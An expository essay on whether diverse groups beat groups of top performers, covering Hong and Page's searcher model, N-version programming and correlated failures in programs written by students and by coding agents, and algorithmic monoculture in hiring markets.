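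### Why the best get stuck in the same places

A searcher stops at any point from which all three of its steps lead to lower values. A group stops only where every member would stop, so the number of points where it can get stuck depends on how many different step lengths its members have between them. The order of the steps affects a searcher's route but not where it can get stuck, so searchers with steps (12, 4, 5) and (4, 5, 12) can get stuck at the same points.

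In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and listed the top searchers on ten rings. On the first ring, the steps 4 and 12 happened to work well, and all nine of the best searchers had both. Together, the nine used only five step lengths: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12. The group gets stuck at a point if its value is higher than the values of the five points at those distances ahead. When values are random, this is true of roughly one point in six.

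Nine searchers drawn at random have about 11 of the 12 step lengths between them, since the chance that all nine lack a given length is 0.75⁹, or about 8%. A point traps the group only if it beats about 11 others, which is true of roughly one point in twelve. The random group has about half as many places to get stuck as the group of best performers, which more than makes up for its members' slightly lower scores.

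### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. It treats a searcher as a function φ that takes each starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where the search stops. There are finitely many possible solutions, exactly one of which is best, and all searchers value them alike. The theorem then assumes that:

- No searcher ever makes a solution worse, and running the same searcher twice in a row achieves no more than running it once.
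- Every searcher fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one searcher in the pool will move on from it.
- One searcher has a higher average score than all the others.
- A group stops only where all its members are stuck.

One group consists of the best N₁ of N searchers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. The other consists of N₁ searchers drawn separately at random from the same pool. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N for which the random group outperforms the selected one.

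Romaniega illustrates this with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Searcher 1 turns a into b and c into d but is stuck at b. Searcher 2 turns b into c but is stuck at a and c. Searcher 3 only turns a into b. Over the four starting points, searcher 1 averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69. If a group containing searchers 1 and 2 starts at a, searcher 1 moves it to b, searcher 2 to c, and searcher 1 to d. Starting from a, a group of copies of searcher 1 stops at b.

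In the proof, as N₁ grows, the random group eventually includes every type of searcher in the pool, and such a group always finds the best solution. If N is then large enough, the draw contains at least N₁ copies of the single best searcher, and these copies fill the selected group. Together they do no better than one of them, which sometimes fails to find the best solution.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

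The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The assumptions imply that the whole pool working together always succeeds, that the best searcher alone sometimes fails, and that copies of one searcher add nothing. It follows immediately that the whole pool beats copies of its best member.

Thompson illustrates the role of the copies with a die whose six faces stand for six searchers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six searchers. In ten thousand throws, the best searcher will almost certainly come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. An employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty people, or fifty clones of one applicant. Real top performers also divide up work, whereas ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would all paint the same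 wall.

She also found an error in the theorem, which can fail if two solutions can have the same value, because a searcher may then move from one to the other without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes the error. According to Grim and colleagues, Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book, so this objection does little to weaken the theorem.

More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover the simulation it is supposed to explain. On the ring, every searcher that reaches the second-highest point stops there unless the highest point is within reach ahead of it. With steps of up to 20 on a ring of 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 1%. The third assumption in the list is therefore almost always false, and the random groups in the simulation averaged about 95 without reliably finding the top.

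Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing searchers' steps position by position. Groups that Thompson assembled to have the maximum possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The replies seem right here. The measure treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both get stuck in the same places. Grim and colleagues built groups that repeated step lengths as little as possible, and these beat random groups throughout their tests. They credit Singer (2019) with showing that, on some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly outperform random ones. So the advantage comes from covering more of the available steps, and random selection is one way to get that coverage.

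Thompson's last complaint was about policy. Page had compared the claim that diversity trumps ability to 1 + 1 = 2, and had recommended keeping the theorem in mind when hiring 200 people from a pool of thousands. Grim and colleagues note that the theorem was later used in a Supreme Court brief on diversity in the armed forces and in arguments that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. They also report Kuehn's (2017) reply that Thompson's objections do not seriously undermine political theorists' use of the result. That defence works for the modest claim that a group of the best individuals is not always the best group, but the claim that diverse groups generally do better needs evidence about when they do, which the original model does not supply.

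### When expertise wins

On a random ring, a searcher's score on one problem does not predict its score on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore regard the top scorers as lucky rather than expert. An expert on cars' fuel economy, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's models as well as this year's.

To model expertise, they made neighbouring points more alike by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining these with straight lines. The average gap between these points is the smoothing factor. On such landscapes, some searchers do well consistently. A step of 1 is good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12 is good for jumping over a valley. At a smoothing factor of 6, more than 99% of the best searchers had each of these steps.

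On completely random rings, nine randomly chosen searchers averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best performers, and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Above a smoothing factor of 4, the best performers took a small lead. At a factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 and the random group averaged 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random groups regained the lead once the longest available step reached about three times the smoothing factor, for instance 24 when the factor was 8. They also gained when members, instead of taking turns, all searched from the same point at once and the group adopted the best result. Reducing the group size helped groups of the best performers.

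The paper's online supplement reports results for groups that mixed top performers with random members. When all nine members searched at once, every mixed group beat both pure groups at every level of smoothness, and groups with three or four top performers did best. When members took turns on smoother landscapes, groups of seven or eight top performers and one or two random members beat groups of nine top performers. On this evidence, a group should usually start with high-ability members and add some who search differently.

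It is uncertain how far this carries over to real teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) also replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models provide no reliable evidence about whether or when diversity beats ability. Even if Grim and colleagues' more favorable reading is right, applying it to a real team would require establishing how smooth the team's problem is and which methods its members have for solving it.

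### Mixing language models or sampling the best one

Developers face a similar choice when they combine the outputs of several language models in an ensemble. In the Mixture-of-Agents method, several models each answer a request, and another model, the aggregator, writes a single response based on their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system built from open models. It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

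Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They kept the prompt and the aggregator the same, but replaced one answer from each of six models with six answers from the best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer, the aggregator's output scored 65.7% with the best model's answers and 59.1% with the mixture. The six models had scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on their own, so the mixture included some much weaker answers.

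A second experiment was kinder to mixing, because its three models had different strengths. One was best at general exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), another at reasoning about short programs (CRUX) and the third at competition mathematics (MATH). Li and colleagues tried 13 ways of dividing six answers among them, with the general model as aggregator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, taking the best mixture separately for each test:

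| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On programming and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than asking the specialist once. But using the specialist requires knowing which model is best for the task. When questions from all three tests were mixed together and one model supplied all six answers, the best single model averaged 59.7%. Two mixtures did slightly better, with 59.9% and 60.0%.

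To separate quality from diversity, Li and colleagues varied the mixtures of models and the randomness of their output, producing about 70 combinations for each test. They fitted a linear regression of the system's accuracy on the average accuracy of the contributing models and the variety of their answers. Both helped, but the models' accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in their average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points in the system's accuracy, depending on the test, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for an increase of one standard deviation in variety.

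Adding a second model helped most when it was about as good as the first. After 30 answers from the general model on MMLU were combined, adding answers from an equally accurate model raised accuracy by around 2%, while adding answers from a model about five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%. Mixing models of similar quality did not always help, since six answers from the equally accurate model alone scored 71.3% and an even mixture of the two scored 70.7%.

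These gains from repeated sampling are compatible with Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that teams of thirty copies were barely better than one. Those teams averaged numerical estimates, which leaves a shared error in place. An aggregator can take a good step from one answer and drop a bad one from another, more like the searchers on the ring. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the aggregator scored 65.7% when it wrote a new answer from the best model's six answers, and 60.2% when it picked the most consistent of the six.

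Li and colleagues also measure variety by how much the answers differ, not by whether the models make the same mistakes. Their experiments score one system at a time. A developer who wants the most accurate product may be right to sample the top-ranked model repeatedly, but if many developers do the same, their products will share that model's errors.

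## The 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program

Software engineers were trying to build programs with independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, N separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All N versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. A mistake in one version then does no harm as long as most versions get that input right.

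The method's appeal rests on a calculation like Condorcet's. If each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on a fraction 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million, less than 1/300 of a single version's failure rate. Some advocates concluded that each version would need less testing, and one suggestion was to order versions by mail from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used the same approach for signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed, but this check could not detect a mistake that both programs made in the same way.

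### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent by having 27 students each write their own version of the same program. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They were graduate students or final-year undergraduates, and 21 of them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

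The program was part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. It took up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false answers, including intermediate results. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

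They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, answered questions by email and let them choose their own algorithms. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

In 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 answers differed from those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Since each input stood for an unusual radar event, Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of operation.

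Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and even the worst was right on 99%. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Yet 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail.

To see how surprising this is, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i failed. If failures were independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input would be

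P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance P₁ that exactly one fails would follow in the same way. The remainder, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance that two or more fail together. For these programs, it implies about 127 such inputs in a million, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence.

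Failures shared by three or more versions were even further from what independence predicts. At the same failure rates, independent versions would fail this way on about one input in two million. It happened on 704 of the million inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.3 inputs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, which makes it unlikely that conversations between classmates or one professor's teaching explain the result.

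Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the shared mistakes.

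### The critics' objections

Nearly all the published criticism came from Avizienis, a professor at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer it point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a casual process, classroom programmers and too little testing. They argued that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, paid two-person teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. They added that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that.

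The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long and some programs were as short as 327 lines. According to the reply, UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less freedom to differ.

Another complaint was that the experiment counted the system as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that cannot produce an answer has still failed. They also repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 answers and got identical results.

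The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a replication by a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The objection remains that all these programmers were students writing small programs. Knight and Leveson accept that their result might not extend to other applications, but the critics' position depended on independence, and they had no test showing it.

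Neither paper concludes that voting is useless. On average, the majority in a group of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. But an engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have expected about one failure in a million, and so would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

The required standard for commercial aircraft is roughly one critical failure in a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

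### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, supplied a model in which the common cause of failure is the difficulty of the inputs. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. This is the input's difficulty. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet, which E denotes, gives

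chance that one version fails = E[θ]

chance that two versions both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on an input with probability E[θ]². The variance of the difficulty adds to this probability, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs can therefore fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their programmers never copy or talk to each other, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

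Suppose each version has a 50% chance of failing on any of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. One version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% that independence predicts. The error correlation ρ is about 0.5, so even an unlimited number of versions is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

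In this example, voting doesn't help, because a majority of three versions fails on half of the hard inputs, just as a single version does. If the same 0.5% failure rate came from 5% of inputs, on which each version fails one time in ten, joint failure would still be 20 times more common than predicted, but a majority of three would fail on only 0.14% of all inputs. As with juries, voting helps only where each version is more likely to be right than wrong.

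### Deliberately different methods

Knight and Leveson concluded that leaving diversity to chance may not be enough. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use deliberately different methods. An input may be hard for method A and easy for method B, so it now has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B. A version from each method fails together with probability

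E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance of two methods' difficulties can be negative, unlike the variance of one method's difficulty. If each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and these do not overlap, a version from one method never fails together with a version from the other, which is better than if they failed independently. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, joint failures are half as common as with two versions from one method.

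A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average for a pair using A and a pair using B. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B².

A mixed pair may still do worse than the better of the two same-method pairs. Suppose the same 1% of inputs are hard for both methods, but A versions fail on 20% of them and B versions on 50%. Two A versions fail together on 0.04% of inputs and a mixed pair on 0.1%. Choosing a team involves the same trade-off between diversity and ability. The guarantee also holds only on average. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, note that both models describe randomly chosen pairs of versions, whereas an engineer needs to know about the particular pair in the system.

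### Programs written by language models

Paying several teams is expensive, so N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, which has revived interest in whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They used five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a total of 23 models, and asked every combination of agent and model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million inputs, 27 of these versions never failed, but 429 inputs caused two or more versions to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

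That ratio of 3.7 understates the problem, because most of the 115 coincidences expected by chance involve one bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Within each language, the observed number of coincidences was between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, though this one looks more like the geometry mistakes that Knight and Leveson found in their students' work.

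Changing the agent made little difference. When both versions in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent. The figure was also 55% for pairs written in different programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Much of the drop in the average came from outvoting the one bad version, which accounted for more than half of all the single versions' failures. When two members of a group shared the circle mistake, the third could not outvote them.

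A broader study, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models, none of them among the largest frontier systems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a majority of three 90% and a majority of five 91%. They also calculated how much of the improvement expected under independence each kind of group achieved:

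| What the versions share or vary | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model therefore mattered most, as one would expect from Littlewood and Miller's argument if different models find different things hard. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible improvement in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time alone and 97% in its strongest pairing.

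The baseline in this study treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation reflects shared difficulty. Researchers who compare language models disagree about whether to remove that effect, but shared difficulty reduces the benefit of voting either way. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them made the same basic mistake of relying on overall totals when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

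Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in October 2026, after the disclosure of serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, reports that most of the code samples published to demonstrate an attack worked only if the server already had another serious weakness. Taylor argues that so many people would not have made such a strange error independently, and blames the AI assistants they had used. This was one programmer's check, ten hours after the disclosure, and people copying each other's samples could have produced the same pattern. A week later, Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported confirmed attacks, so at least some attackers had avoided the mistake.

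## Two employers who rely on one shared ranking of applicants

An engineer who installs several versions of a program controls them all and can pay for variety if it makes the system safer. Employers, however, decide separately how to judge applicants, and each looks after its own hires. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers who can all use the same ranking of applicants, which is more accurate than any ranking they could produce alone. They found that each employer can have good reason to use the shared ranking even though they all make worse hires on average than if each had used its own.

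In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if conditions never change. Earlier warnings about algorithmic monoculture had assumed that sharing one improves decisions in normal times but risks widespread failure when conditions change.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for both firms, but the firms see only rankings with random errors. Each firm chooses between a private ranking, for instance from its own recruiter, and a shared ranking from an outside algorithm. Errors in the two private rankings are independent, while firms that use the algorithm get identical lists. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top name on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining name on its own.

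### An example with three applicants

Suppose one of three applicants is worth 1 to either firm and the other two are worth 0. A shared ranking is correct with probability 0.7, and a private ranking with probability 0.5. Otherwise the ranking is in random order, which still puts the valuable applicant first a third of the time. The valuable applicant is therefore first with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 on the shared ranking and 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.667 on a private one.

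If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two applicants on one list. They miss the good applicant only if the list puts that person last, which happens with probability 0.3/3 = 0.1. So one of them hires the good applicant with probability 0.9, and each firm's chance is 0.45.

If both firms use private rankings, the first hires the good applicant with probability 0.667. If it fails, the second must choose between the good applicant and one other, and its own ranking leads it to the right one with probability 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. The probability that one of the firms hires the good applicant is therefore 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.75 = 0.917, and each firm's chance is about 0.46.

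If only one firm uses the shared ranking, its chance is 0.8 when it hires first and 0.333 × 0.85 = 0.283 when it hires second, an average of 0.54. The other firm's chance is 0.667 when it hires first and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 when it hires second, an average of 0.41.

| A firm's chance of the good hire | Rival uses shared ranking | Rival uses private ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses shared ranking | 0.45 | 0.54 |
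| Firm uses private ranking | 0.41 | 0.46 |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Both then end up slightly worse off than if neither had. They lose out when the shared list has the wrong name at the top. In this example, such a list must be in random order, so its second name is right only half the time, while a fresh private ranking would be right 75% of the time.

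If each firm's private ranking is correct half the time, the firms fall into this trap when the shared ranking is correct between 60% and 75% of the time. Below 60%, a firm would rather keep its own recruiter when its rival uses the shared ranking. Above 75%, both firms gain from sharing. The loss is greatest just above 60%, where firms that share a ranking find the good applicant only 87% of the time.

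### When the paradox arises

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any number of applicants. For any accuracy of the private rankings, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm prefers whatever the other does, although the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used private rankings. The theorem requires two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant whom one of them puts first is still better on average than the one it puts second. If π and σ are the rankings and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first two applicants in π, then E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.
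- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second gets a better applicant on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The preference for the first position means the second firm would rather have a fresh ranking than its rival's, if both are equally accurate. Similarly, a committee filling two posts should choose one person, then meet again another day to make a new ranking for the other post.

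To prove the theorem, Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking. If that ranking is no more accurate than a private one, the firm prefers a private ranking. If it is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to share. At some accuracy in between, 0.6 in the example, the firm does equally well with either. Because of the preference for weaker competition, it would do better if both firms used private rankings. When the shared ranking's accuracy is very slightly above that level, each firm prefers to share, but both still do worse than they would if both used private rankings. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down because each driver does best by taking it.

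Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of error. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three applicants if the errors in their scores follow a normal or Laplace distribution. But with 15 applicants and Laplace errors, a firm can sometimes do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a list one place at a time, with better remaining applicants more likely to be picked, copying makes no difference because the second name on the rival's list is as good a choice as the first available name on an independent one.

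The known losses are mostly small. In one example with three applicants and normally distributed errors, the two hires are worth about 4% less than with private rankings. In another with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct worse cases if a bad employee costs more than they produce, including some in which the total value of the hires is negative.

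### Many firms and many applicants

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to large markets in which applicants also have preferences among firms. An applicant with true value v gets a score of v + X, where X is a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, while under polyculture, each firm judges applicants independently and sees a score with its own error.

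There are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms fill all their jobs. Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their current matches. When applicants' preferences are random and the firms are all the same size, every firm ends up with the same cutoff. Each firm makes offers to everyone it scores above the cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. Under polyculture, an applicant needs just one score above the cutoff to get a job, so whether they get one depends only on their highest score.

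Suppose there are jobs for half the applicants, true values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and scoring errors are evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5. With a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value. With 25 independent firms, each applicant has 25 chances of a lucky score, which raises the cutoff to about 0.96.

| True value | Job under monoculture | Job under polyculture | First-choice job under polyculture |
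|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 80% | over 99.9% | 34% |

As the number of firms grows, polyculture comes closer to selecting the better half of the applicants, whose average value is 0.75. Under monoculture, the average value of the selected applicants stays at 0.67 however many firms there are. Peng and Garg prove that polyculture approaches the ideal selection even if each independent score is much less accurate than the shared one.

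This happens because the largest of many errors is nearly the same for every applicant. In the example, the highest of 25 errors averages 0.46 and can't exceed 0.5, so comparing applicants' best scores is almost the same as comparing their true values. The market removes errors, as averaging did for Galton's crowd, without firms sharing their assessments.

### Why the result reverses with heavy-tailed errors

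The argument fails if employers occasionally overrate someone enormously. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, call an error distribution long-tailed if, for any fixed amount d,

Pr[X > x + d | X > x] → 1 as x grows

In words, an error that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by d. With such errors and many independent firms, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the same number regardless of true value, so the firms together select applicants no better than a lottery would.

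Suppose two applicants have true values of 1 and 0. When there are many firms, the cutoff is high, and both need a large error in their favour to clear it. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the better applicant is about 17 times as likely as the other to clear a cutoff of 3 at any one firm, and 43 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 4. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the better applicant is only 23% more likely to clear a cutoff of 10 and 2% more likely to clear a cutoff of 100. Exponential errors lie in between, with the better applicant 2.7 times as likely to clear any high cutoff. In Peng and Garg's simulation with exponential errors, adding firms made little difference to who got a job.

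Peng and Garg compare this to judging students by their best result in a long series of tests. If test scores occasionally include huge flukes, the best result mostly shows who had the biggest fluke. Their average results would still reveal their ability, provided the errors have a finite average, but a hiring market does not average employers' assessments. Whether polyculture helps real employers therefore depends partly on how often they make extreme mistakes in an applicant's favour.

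### Why some applicants may prefer monoculture

In Peng and Garg's basic model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their first choice, because a score that clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them. Under polyculture, people often have to settle for whichever firm happened to overrate them. In the example, an applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture and a 40% chance of getting no job. Under polyculture, the same applicant is almost certain to get a job but has only a 14% chance of getting their first choice.

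The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one in both systems. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses this point as its main reply to the fear that monoculture increases systemic rejection.

If applicants mostly want to work for the same few firms, fewer of them can get their first choice under either monoculture or polyculture. Peng and Garg simulated such markets with 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 jobs each. Employers still hired better applicants under polyculture, and applicants who found jobs still got ones they liked better under monoculture.

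Polyculture also rewards people who send more applications, because each one is another chance of a lucky score, while under monoculture extra applications don't help. This can be unfair, because applying can be expensive. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. It can also make selection less accurate, since a weak applicant who sends many applications can displace a strong one who sends few.

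### How large the loss can be

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how much total value firms can lose when each does what is best for itself. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) answered this for any number of firms and rankings in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They proved that the highest total value the firms could get from the available rankings is at most twice their total in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The ratio of these two totals is called the price of anarchy.

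The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, some of the people a firm hires in the best arrangement have already been hired by another firm before its turn. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium total is at least half of that value, because they all have jobs there. Otherwise, at least half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could expect to get its share by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. No firm gains from switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

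The last step assumes that rankings are more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one, wherever the others are placed. Normal errors, Laplace errors and the usual Mallows model all satisfy this assumption. If bias makes the wrong order up to 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as the right one, the bound loosens to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². For example, if the wrong order can be twice as likely, the bound is 5. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

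Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the bound of 2 can't be improved. In their example, a large pool contains two valuable applicants, one slightly better than the other. One ranking always puts the best applicant first and everyone else in random order, while another puts both valuable applicants near the top. If all firms use the first ranking, they almost never find the second-best applicant and get about half the possible value. Yet each firm keeps using it because whichever firm hires first will get the best applicant. Both rankings are shared, so the loss comes from competition for one person, not from sharing a ranking.

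Kleinberg and colleagues find the bound reassuring, but it still allows firms to lose half the possible value. It also assumes that no employee has negative value, which excludes Kleinberg and Raghavan's worst cases. More importantly, it compares firms' choices with the best use of the available rankings, so it does not count what firms lose if recruiters lose their jobs and independent rankings disappear from the market.

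These models also assume that every firm hires someone. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same scores and can each interview only a few people. If ten firms have one interview each and all interview the top scorer, at most one of them makes a hire. If that person has a 90% chance of passing and all the firms would reach the same verdict, each firm has, on average, a 9% chance of making a hire. A firm that was the only one to interview someone with a 60% chance of passing would have a 60% chance.

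Firms that take competition into account spread their interviews across the ranking. A firm might interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second. When interviews are scarce, this produces nearly as many hires as a central planner could arrange, and up to N times as many as when all N firms pursue the top scorers. But each firm needs to know how many rivals are interviewing the same people. Baek and colleagues calculate that even in a simple choice between two pools of applicants, a firm might need hundreds of its own past cases to work this out. They conclude that the hiring platform would have to publish the information.

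### Whether independent judgment is a realistic alternative

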